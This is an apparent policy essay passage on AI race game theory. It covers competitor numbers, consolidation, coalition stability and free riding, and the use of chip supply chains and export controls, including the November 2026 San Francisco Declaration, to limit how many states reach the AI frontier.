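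It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. In a separate test, another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. The game's setback harms only the winner, so it leaves out the shared catastrophe that produces Polborn's and Gan's results. The human experiment that inspired the study had two players per race, so it couldn't test the effect of adding competitors. These experiments therefore give little reason to believe or doubt that the number of competitors matters, and the case that it does still rests on theory.

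### The case for and against consolidation

If more competitors make a race more dangerous, governments could try to reduce their number. Armstrong and colleagues recommended encouraging groups to merge. A government could also help one developer get well ahead of the rest. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, find that a large enough subsidy to a single developer can produce any level of safety, because a developer with a big lead can be careful and still win.

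Gan's figures suggest that merging labs reduces risk much less than an agreement to slow down does. Going from three labs to two lowers the risk from 75% to 53%, while a rule that slows all three lowers it to 6%. A smaller field may still help if it makes such a rule easier to negotiate.

Consolidation would also concentrate power, a drawback the models leave out almost entirely. In Armstrong's model, a safe AI counts as a success whoever controls it, and enmity measures only how much the teams mind losing to each other. The public may mind a great deal if one company or government ends up with far more capable AI than anyone else, even if the system never malfunctions. Gan's labs count only their own gains and losses, and his model has no prices or customer demand. Anyone who uses such models to argue for a single developer has to account for these drawbacks separately, and they could be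 large enough to change the conclusion.

A single developer may also be less careful than the models assume, because competition can slow firms down as well as speed them up. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that a firm may delay releasing an AI product to learn from its rivals' experience. A merged company would have no rivals to learn from and less reason to wait.

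Established companies would have an obvious interest in a limit on the number of developers, especially one that came with subsidies, so their support for such a limit is hard to interpret. In the UChicago Harris article, Bueno de Mesquita suggests more generously that firms may want common rules because the rules would relieve them of the pressure to sacrifice safety. Firms can have both motives. It is more useful to ask whether a rule slows the established companies themselves. In Gan's model, a licensing system that kept out a fourth lab would keep the risk at 75% instead of letting it rise to 81%, but the three existing labs would race as before while the law protected them from new competitors.

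Competition law is a further obstacle, since rivals that agree to hold back a product can look like a cartel. Gan thinks regulators could treat agreements about the pace of research differently from agreements about prices or output, though he doesn't claim an exemption would be harmless. Slower research could leave more compute for serving customers but delay better models, so customers might gain or lose.

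The hardest objection to answer is that even a few rivals can race recklessly. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two competing firms may both run at full speed indefinitely. The pressure on two governments could be even stronger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that officials who cannot accept falling behind a rival might tolerate a double-digit percentage chance of losing control of AI. Fear of a shared disaster may not stop competitors either. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds conditions in which they deploy as fast as they can even though they expect to end up worse off.

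*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the usual view that two rivals are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does. It argues that racing makes the opponent more likely to race and that advocates of racing may overestimate the prize. If that is right, two governments could each have good reason to hold back. But they would have to believe it themselves, and in September both Washington and Beijing rejected the idea of a slowdown.

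Armstrong's formula shows how consolidation could fail for this reason. Suppose five companies compete with an enmity of 0.4 and µ is 1, which gives a risk of 50%. Their governments then merge them into two national projects, each of which regards the other's victory as no better than a disaster, so enmity rises to 1. The risk is still 50%, because the higher enmity offsets the smaller number of competitors. A merger of companies within one country is therefore more likely to help if it doesn't turn a commercial race into a national one.

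The number of competing states can hardly fall further, because the United States and China are already the only two clear frontier states and they can't merge. They can only change how much each stands to lose if the other wins, or agree on a common pace.

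## Free riding and the size of a coalition that holds together

Some governments may agree on a common pace for AI while others free ride. Economists have studied this problem for decades in treaties on pollution and fishing, where countries that refuse to sign still benefit from cleaner air and more fish. They often find that only a few countries will stay in such a treaty, even when every country would be much better off if all of them took part. How far this applies to AI depends on what a country gains by staying out and how badly it can then hurt the members.

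A coalition is stable if no member would do better by leaving (internal stability) and no outsider would do better by joining (external stability). Claude d'Aspremont and colleagues used these conditions in 1983 to study price cartels, which have a similar weakness because a firm outside the cartel can sell at the higher price without cutting its own output. In *International Environmental Agreements*, Carraro and Siniscalco distinguish whether an environmental treaty is profitable from whether it is stable. Every member may be better off than with no treaty, yet each may prefer to leave while the others stay in.

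### Ten equal states

In a model of ten equal states, each state either restrains its AI developers or doesn't. A state that restrains them gives up 2.5 and provides a benefit of 1 to every state, including itself. A state that did this alone would have a net loss of 1.5. If all ten did it, each would receive 10 and give up 2.5, for a net gain of 7.5.

| States that restrain | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
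|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 |
| One | −1.5 | 1 |
| Two | −0.5 | 2 |
| Three | 0.5 | 3 |
| Four | 1.5 | 4 |
| Nine | 6.5 | 9 |
| Ten | 7.5 | – |

Exactly three states restrain themselves. Each stays because its departure would end the agreement. The other two would stop, because continuing would lose them 0.5 each, and the state that left would get nothing instead of 0.5. A fourth state doesn't join because the three will continue without it, and it gets 3 outside but would get only 1.5 inside. An agreement of all ten would lose a member, since leaving raises a state's payoff from 7.5 to 9 and the other nine would still gain by continuing.

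The three-member coalition produces a total gain of 22.5, compared with 75 if all ten actors exercised restraint. The seven outsiders, who give up nothing, receive 21 of the 22.5.

Barrett (1998) derives the general rule for such games in *A Theory of International Cooperation*. If c is the cost of restraint and d is the benefit each restraining state brings to every member, the stable number of members is the smallest whole number above c/d. The total number of states doesn't appear in the formula, so a hundred such states would also form a coalition of three. Raising the cost makes the coalition larger.

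| Cost of restraint | Stable number of members | Total gain from that coalition | Total gain if all ten restrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 17 | 85 |
| 2.5 | 3 | 22.5 | 75 |
| 5.5 | 6 | 27 | 45 |
| 9.5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

All ten states stay in the agreement only when restraint is barely worth its cost. At a cost of 9.5, the agreement collapses if any state leaves. At a cost of 1.5, two states can benefit from restraint even if no others join them, so the other eight can leave it to them. Barrett concludes that countries find it hardest to sustain cooperation when they have most to gain from it. For AI, this means that if a pause removes a great deal of danger at little cost, more states can safely leave it to others.

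The exception is a state that gains more from its own restraint than it gives up, because it will hold back whatever the others do. Barrett thinks this explains much of the success of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out chemicals damaging to the ozone layer. Every industrial country gained so much from a ban that it would have wanted one even if no other country had joined. Likewise, a government might stop a project without waiting for a treaty if it expected the project to go wrong on its own soil.

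The result of three signatories also depends on the shape of the cost curve. FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, works through an earlier model of Barrett's in which ten countries choose how much pollution to cut. Three countries again sign, and each triples its cuts from 40 units to 120 while the other seven stay at 40. The total net benefit rises from 38,000 to 57,200, compared with 200,000 under full cooperation. With other cost curves, anywhere from none to all of the countries sign. Nobody has measured the cost curve for AI restraint, so the example shows how free riding limits an agreement but doesn't predict how many states would join one.

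Barrett (2000), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, points out that every country with a stake may sign a treaty and still free ride, because each promises too little. For example, a hundred states could sign a cap on training runs that was higher than any run they planned.

### When every capable state has to restrain

Suppose instead that the benefit of 10 arrives only if all ten states restrain. If even one refuses, no state benefits, and each state that restrained loses 2.5. A state that left the full coalition would lose its net gain of 7.5, so none leaves. But no state wants to restrain alone either. Full restraint and no restraint are therefore both stable. Game theorists call this an assurance game because each state will restrain if it is confident enough that the others will.

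Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, distinguishes choices that are self-enforcing once people expect them from choices that need a contract or coercion. Restraint in the assurance game is self-enforcing, whereas free riders need outside pressure. Finke thinks every state able to host frontier development would probably sign an agreement. The assurance game allows that outcome, but also one in which everyone waits for everyone else.

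A state can expect to gain by restraining if the chance that all nine others do so is above 25%, because it gives up 2.5 for a chance at 10. If the others decide independently, each must be about 86% likely to restrain. With twenty states and the same stakes, each must be about 93% likely to do so. The number of states still matters here, even though none is tempted to free ride, because each extra state is one more that might not restrain.

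Agreement is also harder when states differ in how much safety they want. Economists call a benefit a weakest-link good when the smallest contribution sets the level for everyone. According to *Public good agreements under the weakest‐link technology*, players need policy coordination to provide such a good only when they are unequal, and that coordination fails unless some of them can pay others. With payments, even a coalition of all players can be stable, but the differences that help stability tend to come with small gains from cooperation. In an AI agreement, the government least worried about AI would set the level of restraint, and the more worried ones might have to pay it to accept a stricter limit.

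### When an outsider can overtake the members

In the original example, outsiders do not harm the members. A variant keeps the same costs and benefits, but each outsider also gains 1 by getting ahead of the members, which takes 0.2 from each member. The outsider keeps this gain even if the members later resume.

Three members would now lose 0.9 each, because the seven outsiders together take 1.4 from each of them. Four members would gain 0.3 each, but any of them could leave and keep a head start worth 1, even if the other three gave up restraint at once. A state that left an agreement of all ten would raise its gain from 7.5 to 10. Members do better by leaving whatever the coalition's size, so it falls apart.

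This can happen with only two states. In Barrett's model, two countries can always sustain an agreement that benefits both, because if one leaves, the other stops restraining and the leaver loses everything it had gained from the agreement. A lasting head start weakens that threat. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) therefore seems right to compare alternative agreements by how much the first defector would raise its chance of winning the race. It adds that an agreement is more stable if it greatly reduces the chance of catastrophe, since a defector then gives up more safety.

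Secrecy makes free riding harder to deter. Barrett argues that a treaty that can deter withdrawal can also deter cheating without extra measures, because the worst a cheat can do is behave like a non-member. That works if the other members notice the cheating immediately. A state that trains a model in secret builds up its lead before anyone responds, so it may gain from cheating even where it wouldn't gain from withdrawing openly.

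Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, estimates how long two powers could keep this temptation in check. In the paper's example, the follower starts six months behind and needs twelve months to catch a leader that has stopped, because about 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and fewer of these remain as the gap closes. But both sides keep adding chips during the pause, so by month 24 a secret push would take only 5.7 months to reach the level at which the leader stopped.

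With less warning, each side needs better monitoring. After 18.9 months, catch-up time falls below about 6.9 months, and monitoring then costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, and doubling the cost rules out the agreement from the start. If the follower had as many chips as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

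Gan's inputs are assumptions about a scenario, so the dates are much less informative than the direction of the changes. Mutual racing remains an equilibrium throughout his model, so even when monitoring is cheap enough to make cooperation possible, each government has to expect the other to cooperate.

### Loss of control, misuse and strategic position

Loss of control could fit either the free-riding case or the assurance case, depending on how dangerous each project is. Suppose ten states each run a project with an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is 40%, and it falls to 5% if nine of them stop. The tenth state can then free ride, getting most of the benefit while it carries on. If each project instead has a 90% chance, stopping nine only lowers the risk from near certainty to 90%. Restraint is then worth little unless every state takes part, which makes it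 an assurance game.

But the holdout has to believe this. A government that trusts its own engineers to keep control of a powerful model may put the risk at 5% when others put it at 90%. It will then treat the agreement as a chance to free ride or get ahead, whatever the true risk is.

Preventing misuse often depends on the weakest link, because a terrorist group that wants a model's help designing a pathogen needs only one supplier. If nine countries keep such a model away from the public and the tenth lets anyone download it, the nine gain little. This may not be an assurance game for the tenth country, though. If most of the attacks happen elsewhere, it bears little of the harm and has no strong reason of its own to join, so the others would have to reward it for joining or penalise it for staying out. When companies keep their models on their own servers and block most dangerous requests,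 each additional careful company reduces misuse somewhat, and the situation is closer to ordinary free riding.

Loss of strategic position fits the overtaking case, because a government that fears a rival's army or intelligence service will have better AI is worried about the same head start that breaks up the coalition. This is the hardest of the three risks for an agreement between the United States and China to address, since each already suspects the other of wanting to get ahead.

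The risks also affect one another. A head start is valuable only if the state that wins it can control what it builds. If both governments believed that the next generation of models would probably escape control, building them first would lose most of its appeal, and the contest would be much more like an assurance game. Evidence about how controllable these models are could therefore change the prospects for an agreement even if the number of states and their capabilities stayed the same.

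### Why small groups have an advantage

In 1965 the economist Mancur Olson argued that small groups cooperate more easily than large ones. A natural objection is that states deal with each other repeatedly, so even a large group could threaten to punish defectors. The ten states in the example could all promise to abandon restraint forever if one broke the agreement. If they believed the promise, none of them would break it.

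Barrett shows why they shouldn't believe the threat. The nine states that carried out the punishment would give up their own gains too. They could get 7.5 each by forgiving the defector and starting again. Under a milder punishment, in which the defector makes amends by restraining alone, they would get only 1 each. They would rather forgive, and the defector knows this. In a world of only three such states, forgiving brings 0.5 and punishing brings 1, so the threat is believable. The limit is again three states, even though this version allows them to meet as often as they like.

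*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) found that treaties achieve little when many countries share a resource. But later work shows that a "small" group can be quite large. In one example, 150 countries hold together, each giving up 149 to receive 150. In other examples, even a group of three does not hold together.

Schelling measures the problem by the size of the smallest group that gains from restraint when nobody else shows it. He calls this number k. In the ten-state example, k is three, and adding an eleventh state wouldn't change it because outsiders do no harm. Where outsiders do harm, k can rise quickly as their number grows.

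Schelling gives the example of a harbour that becomes clogged when more than 40 ships use it at once. If there are 100 shipowners with one ship each, and 90 of them agree to sail only a third of the time, they have 30 ships out at once, which leaves room for the ten owners who refuse. With 120 owners, all of them have to agree, since a third of 120 is already 40. In the same way, new developers could leave no room for non-signatories in an AI agreement that depends on keeping the total danger below some level.

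Grouping the actors under fewer decision-makers can solve the free-riding problem without removing any actors. Ten companies, six American and four Chinese, are within twelve months of the frontier. If they faced the payoffs in the ten-state example and acted separately, only three would exercise restraint. If each government decided for all its companies, all ten would be restrained, because six and four are both more than k, so each national group would gain from restraint whatever the other did. This is the best argument for moving the decision from companies to governments, though rivalry between the two governments could undo the gain, as it could with a merger into two national projects.

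### The chance that somebody breaks ranks

The number of actors matters even if the incentives are good. Suppose that each actor has a 5% chance of defecting during an agreement, perhaps after a change of government or because of a reckless chief executive. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one of n actors defects is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. In the right-hand column of the table, each actor still has a 5% chance of defecting, but half of that chance comes from a shared shock that makes every actor defect together.

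| Number of actors | At least one defects, independent chances | At least one defects, half the risk shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 7% |
| 5 | 23% | 14% |
| 10 | 40% | 25% |
| 20 | 64% | 42% |

Actors are unlikely to decide completely independently whether to leave an agreement. A discovery that made training much cheaper would tempt every developer at once, and a crisis over Taiwan could drive the American and Chinese governments out in the same week. Shared causes lower the chance of at least one defection but make it far more likely that every actor leaves. The right-hand column shows a 2.5% chance that all twenty actors leave together, which would almost never happen if they decided independently.

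One defection may also provoke others, which doesn't change the chance of the first but affects whether the agreement survives. The chance of at least one defection also grows over time. If the 5% is an annual risk, two independent actors have a 40% chance of at least one defection over five years, the same as ten actors in a single year.

Even actors who all want the best for everyone can abandon restraint by mistake. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any member can take an action that affects everyone. If each member acts on their own judgement, the action happens more often than it should, because the most optimistic member decides for the whole group.

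Suppose that resuming training would do 1 unit of harm, but each laboratory's estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Any one laboratory has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking that resuming would do good. With five laboratories, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 58%. If they averaged their estimates and followed the result, the chance of a mistake would be just over 1%. To reduce this risk, Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which an actor gives weight to what the rest of the group thinks before acting alone.

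Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, starts from the similar problem of the winner's curse. Whoever wins an auction may have paid too much, since everybody else thought the item was worth less. An experienced bidder allows for this and offers less. A laboratory could reason the same way when it sees that four others with similar evidence have held back. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that the curse does not afflict all agents. How far it affects an actor depends largely on whether the actor allows for its own possible error, and a laboratory that profits from optimism may be slow to do so.

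*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects more strongly that unilateral action is often valuable, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record doesn't support their principle. This is a serious objection to conformity as a general rule, but it is weaker against a temporary pause, because a laboratory can still resume after waiting too long but may not be able to undo the harm from resuming too early.

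The 58% figure also depends on the laboratories' errors being independent. Frontier developers read the same papers and hire from one another, so they probably share many mistakes. If their errors were identical, five laboratories would be no more likely than one to resume wrongly, and averaging their views wouldn't help.

### Unequal actors

Counting every actor equally is misleading when some matter much more than others. Schelling suggests counting an actor as two if it affects others twice as strongly and they affect it twice as strongly. By this rule, a state as large as four of the ten in the example would exercise restraint alone, since four is more than k, and the smaller states would free ride on its restraint.

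The United States comes closest to that position, as its top laboratories have an estimated sixteen times as much compute as China's. American restraint would remove a large share of the danger. But an AI catastrophe wouldn't necessarily harm Americans sixteen times as much, so the second half of Schelling's condition may not hold. Unlike the equal states in the original example, the leader also has the most to lose if others overtake it, which gives it another reason to hold out.

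Inequality between actors also changes what the defection figures mean. If twenty actors each have an independent 5% chance of defecting, the chance that at least one defects is 64%. If only two of them could reach the frontier during the pause, the chance that at least one of those two defects is 10%. Defection by the other eighteen would matter little, as long as they can't get enough chips or somebody else's model weights.

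## Chip supply as a way to keep the number of actors small

Chips are easier to control than model weights because they are physical objects made in a handful of factories. If the states that make them refused to sell to outsiders, a country that hoped to free ride on a pause, or to overtake the states observing it, would be shut out of frontier development. This doesn't require the outsider's consent, so the idea appeals to people who doubt that enough states would ever join an agreement voluntarily.

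### From lithography machine to data centre

AI chips are made with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML produces. The machines use very short-wavelength light to print the finest parts of a chip's circuits onto a silicon disc. ASML builds the light source in San Diego and buys the mirrors from the German firm Zeiss, so the American and German governments also have some influence over the machines.

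TSMC, in Taiwan, uses these machines to make almost all the leading AI chips, according to Stanford's 2026 AI Index, as summarised in La Nación's *Estados Unidos concentra la mayor cantidad de centros de datos*. Its main competitor is Samsung's foundry in South Korea. TSMC has expanded into the United States, but most of its technology and know-how remain in Taiwan.

The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed it data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea are the main suppliers, followed by Micron of the United States. Packaging then joins the processor and the memory on one base. Nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, so Epoch AI can track them through customs records, as 何 (2026) explains in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*.

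American companies design most AI chips, and Nvidia is by far the largest of them. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports an Epoch AI estimate that Nvidia's Blackwell chips, on sale since late 2024, provided half the peak computing power of all AI chips sold by mid-2026. Blackwell's share was about 73% when Epoch measured how many AI agents the chips could run at once, which depends heavily on memory. Google's newest chip, the TPU v7, had about 14% on that measure. Google develops its TPUs with Broadcom, which shipped roughly 800,000 of them in one recent quarter, according to Epoch.

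| Step | Main companies | Location | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands | One maker |
| Chip manufacture | TSMC | Taiwan | Almost all leading AI chips |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | Three main makers |
| Packaging | TSMC, ASE | Taiwan | Nearly all advanced AI chips |
| Design | Nvidia, Google with Broadcom, AMD | United States | Nvidia's Blackwell alone has half of peak calculating power |
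| Ownership | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | United States | 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025 |

These factories have almost no spare capacity. In 2026 TSMC and the big memory makers reported far more orders than they could fill, and some customers offered double the usual price, according to the Institute for Progress. The shortage should help an agreement, because an outsider would struggle to place a large order unnoticed. But high prices also make smuggling more profitable.

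### Where the chips end up

The United States has received 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 and China about 10%, according to the October 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. China's share includes the chips it makes itself. That leaves about 18% for all other countries.

The American share is growing. It was between 60% and 63% of each year's new compute from 2022 to 2024, 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to the Epoch figures in Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter. China has received 18% of the chips by number. The average chip in China is therefore about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere.

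China's share is smaller still when compute is counted by owner. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies. According to the notes to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, this count covers chips sold to companies based in mainland China and excludes smuggled ones. The 5% and 10% estimates use different methods and cover different periods, so the gap between them doesn't measure smuggling.

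Control of compute is also concentrated within the United States. OpenAI gets most of its compute from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic gets most of its from Google and Amazon. A government that wanted to slow these two leading developers could do much of it through those five companies.

### The argument for controlling the frontier through chips

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

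1. Training a frontier model takes a large number of advanced chips.
2. A few companies in a few states make those chips.
3. Those states can agree on who may have them.
4. A small group of states can therefore limit who reaches the frontier, even among states that never sign an agreement.

The conclusion also depends on the unstated condition that the chips stay with the buyers the suppliers approved. Much of the evidence against the argument concerns this condition.

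How many chips count as a large number is open to dispute. Repeating xAI's Grok 4 run in 100 days would take about 145,000 H100s, but repeating GPT-5's would take only about 19,000. It would be hard to collect 145,000 chips in secret, but 19,000 is only about 2% of the TPUs that Broadcom shipped in a single quarter, so a supplier group would have to track small shipments as well as large ones. The number of chips needed also falls as training methods improve, which limits how long any control on chips can work.

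### Chinese chips and memory

The best-supported premise is that few states make advanced chips. China is the only serious exception, and export controls hold back its chipmakers. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell them EUV machines, and since December 2024 the United States has restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, can still print fine circuits by exposing the same layer several times with older machines, but every extra pass adds cost and another chance of a defect. Chinese firms such as CXMT have had to develop their own high-bandwidth memory, a technology that Korean companies have been improving for a decade.

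By Epoch's figures, everything China has received since 2022, including imports, comes to about 10% of the world's AI compute, so its own factories must have supplied less than that. Chinese demand for foreign chips also suggests a shortage at home. Between December 2025 and May 2026, American companies applied to sell China more than 3.4 million AI chips, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee figures reported in *США разрешили отправить в Китай почти 900 тысяч ИИ-ускорителей Nvidia и AMD* (2026). Some buyers may have preferred Nvidia's products, but they probably would not have wanted so many if Huawei could have met their needs. Epoch also estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to a semiconductor supply shock.

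All of this describes the past few years, but an agreement would have to hold in future ones. Export controls keep Chinese chipmakers' strongest competitor out of their large home market, which gives the Chinese firms money and a reason to improve. This probably wouldn't matter much during a one-year pause, but over ten years it could mean that limiting chip supply no longer keeps the number of actors small.

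### What the November supply accord commits its members to

On 15 November 2026, a group of governments signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. It is the closest thing so far to an agreement among the states that supply AI chips, and is part of Pax Silica, a technology supply chain initiative that the United States launched in December 2025. The official announcement and text, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints, list ten governments: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026) reports that the Financial Times counted nine.

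The signatories promise very little. They agree that sensitive technologies whose theft or illicit transfer would give hostile actors an advantage need protection, as does critical infrastructure such as ports, power supplies and data networks. They call protecting these "a shared endeavor" and resolve to set up working groups. The United States has proposed five, on subjects ranging from AI adoption to supply chain security.

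The declaration doesn't ban any sales, cap anybody's compute, provide for inspections or penalise members that ignore it. It refers to cooperation in enforcing "our respective policies", which leaves each government with its own export rules. Mint's *India joins US-led pact to safeguard AI supply chains from China* cites a Financial Times report that the members also plan a joint list of technologies that need more protection. A shared list could be the start of common export controls, but the declaration doesn't mention such a list. WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026) reports that officials at the signing meeting discussed what the working groups could deliver over the next six months.

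Taiwan, where TSMC makes the chips, and the Netherlands, home of ASML, are the two most important foreign suppliers, but neither is among the ten. Taiwan takes part in Pax Silica, as Bean explains in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, but did not sign this declaration. The Netherlands attended the first Pax Silica summit without signing the summit's declaration, according to KBS World's *US-Led AI Supply Chain Coalition Resolves to Pursue Cooperation*. It joined Pax Silica in 2026, and Mint reports that it is due to sign the San Francisco text a week after the others, along with Germany, Sweden and the European Commission.

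Pax Silica is also meant to speed up its members' AI development. The founding *Pax Silica Declaration* describes AI as "a transformative force for our long-term prosperity". Jacob Helberg, the American official who runs the initiative, presented it at the Hudson Institute as part of a plan to "win the AI race". The accord is some evidence that supplier states can cooperate to keep technology from China, but hardly any that they would refuse to sell to one another for the sake of a pause. TSMC, ASML and the memory makers would lose a large part of their growth if they did.

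Even the American government is divided over much smaller steps. In November Trump ordered a crackdown on companies suspected of smuggling Nvidia chips to China, the third he had authorised in 2026. His commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, reportedly opposed it. Business Today's *Nvidia chip row effect?* describes the dispute.

### Smuggled, rented and licensed chips

Even if suppliers agree on who may have chips, others can still get them. The table compares the main routes by which advanced chips have reached, or might have reached, Chinese companies. The last column divides the number of chips by the 145,000 needed for the Grok 4 run. It counts every chip as one H100, which slightly understates the AMD chips among the licensed exports.

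| Route | Number of chips | What happened | Grok 4-sized runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected smuggling through Malaysia, 2024–25 | Perhaps 80,000 | Probably delivered | 0.6 |
| Exports to China that Washington licensed, December 2025 to May 2026 | 879,868 | None shipped by 11 May | 6 |
| Nvidia's requests for Chinese companies' data centres in South-East Asia | Over 1.1 million | Returned without a decision | 7.6 |

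The smuggling figure comes from a mismatch in trade records that Juniewicz reported in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The missing $3.2 billion would buy about 80,000 chips at $40,000 each, a plausible price for a chip and its share of the server. The estimate may be too high, since customs records can disagree for innocent reasons and some of the servers may have held other kinds of chip, but it also leaves out any smuggling through other countries. If it is roughly right, smuggling brought in enough chips for four GPT-5-sized training runs at once, although the buyers would have to gather the chips in one place to use them that way.

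Rented chips stay outside China. ByteDance, TikTok and Alibaba Cloud wanted the 1.1 million chips for data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and American officials feared that such sites would let Chinese companies get round the controls, which the Commerce Department tightened in November. Rented chips are less of a problem for an agreement than smuggled ones, because the host government and the cloud provider can cut a customer off within hours. But they have to know who the customer is, and a developer could hide behind a company registered elsewhere.

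Licensed exports could do by far the most to undo the controls, because they are legal. In October 2022 the United States barred sales of the H100 and its predecessor to China. Three years later it began to license the H200, which calculates about as fast as the H100 and has more memory. By May 2026 it had approved 21 of 54 applications, rejected one and returned nine, and 23 were still under review. ByteDance and Tencent each got approval for 150,000 chips, enough for either to repeat the Grok 4 training run without help. Together, the approved chips would have more than tripled the roughly 380,000 H100-equivalents that Chinese laboratories seem to have now.

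Very little of this seems to have reached China. Nvidia has stopped sending H200s there, and the Institute for Progress notes that it reportedly moved production capacity from the H200 to its newer Vera Rubin chips. By then it had made 250,000 H200s for Chinese customers. So the chips stayed out of China at least partly because American customers wanted the factory capacity, even though the US government had been willing to allow the sales. A restraint agreement could not safely depend on a market shortage, or on a licensing policy that one administration can reverse.

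### Chips that buyers already own

Export controls can't recall chips that have already been sold, but this matters less the faster new chips are added. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. The compute in each quarter's sales has grown more slowly, by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Josh You in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. If either rate continued, between 60% and 70% of the compute that exists a year from now would be in chips that nobody has bought yet. Suppliers therefore control most of the compute that any long race would use.

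If the members stopped building more chips for themselves during a pause, the existing stock would no longer shrink as a share of the total. An outsider that only wants to reach the level at which the members stopped needs a fixed number of chips, whatever share of the world's supply that is. On the rough total above, the Chinese state could already pool enough chips for two training runs the size of Grok 4's. Later frontier models may have taken more compute than Grok 4, so this doesn't prove that China could match them. But a supply cut-off that began tomorrow would do much more to limit how far China could go beyond the present frontier than to stop it getting there.

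The same cut-off would work far better against a country that starts with few chips. Supplier states could probably keep France and the few other possible entrants below the frontier for years. Chip control can therefore hold the number of frontier states at about two, but it is very unlikely to reduce it to one.

### Beijing's objection and an agreement that includes China

China is the outsider that matters most to an American pause, and it sees the chip controls as containment. On 12 November, a BBC reporter asked the foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning whether a spying scandal involving Nvidia might lead to tighter controls. She told the United States to stop using such stories "as a pretext for imposing technology restrictions" (China's Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on November 12, 2026*, 2026). Asked about the San Francisco Declaration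 four days later, she said that AI is the common wealth of all humanity and that nobody should form closed, exclusive "small circles" in the field (etnet, *美與9國構建AI供應鏈安全框架*, 2026).

*San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, more bluntly accused the signatories of "politicizing and blockading the AI supply chain" and predicted that their own companies would lose markets if they excluded China.

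When the State Department launched Pax Silica, it said the initiative was not meant to isolate any one country, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). That claim is hard to reconcile with Helberg's talk of winning a race. The controls may be justified on security grounds, but Beijing is right that holding China back is one of their purposes.

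The same controls could support an agreement meant to include China if they targeted states outside the agreement instead. As a member, China would share the American interest in keeping third countries from overtaking both of them, and both governments could refuse to supply any state that stayed outside. China would have to help enforce the controls, because if it didn't and its chip production grew, Huawei could sell to every customer the others had turned away. The premise that a few states can agree will therefore come to depend on China's cooperation as Chinese chips improve.

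Taiwan would complicate such an arrangement. The treaty would rely on TSMC's factories there for much of its enforcement, but Taiwan could hardly sign it alongside China, because Beijing claims the island as its own territory and few governments recognise it as a state.

Sales to China itself are a harder problem. Access to chips is probably the most valuable thing the United States could offer in return for restraint, but every chip it sold would shorten China's catch-up time if the agreement collapsed. In Gan's model of a pause between two powers, giving the follower as many chips as the leader cuts its catch-up time by more than half. Withholding the chips would keep the longer catch-up time as a safety margin, but it would give China less reason to join the agreement and more reason to build its own chip factories.

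China would also have to believe that the supply would last. Since 2022 Washington has banned chip sales, licensed some of them and tightened its rules again, so Beijing would be unwise to give up its own chip industry in exchange for an American promise. China could also threaten to withhold rare earths, because it dominates the supply of these metals, which makers of electronics and military equipment need. Before the Shenzhen summit American officials were pressing it to export more of them. The two governments could in principle agree to depend on each other, China for chips and the United States for rare earths, but there is no public sign that they have discussed it. The *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (Xinhua, 2026), which Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin issued in Shenzhen, covers oil products and nuclear risks but doesn't mention AI or chips.

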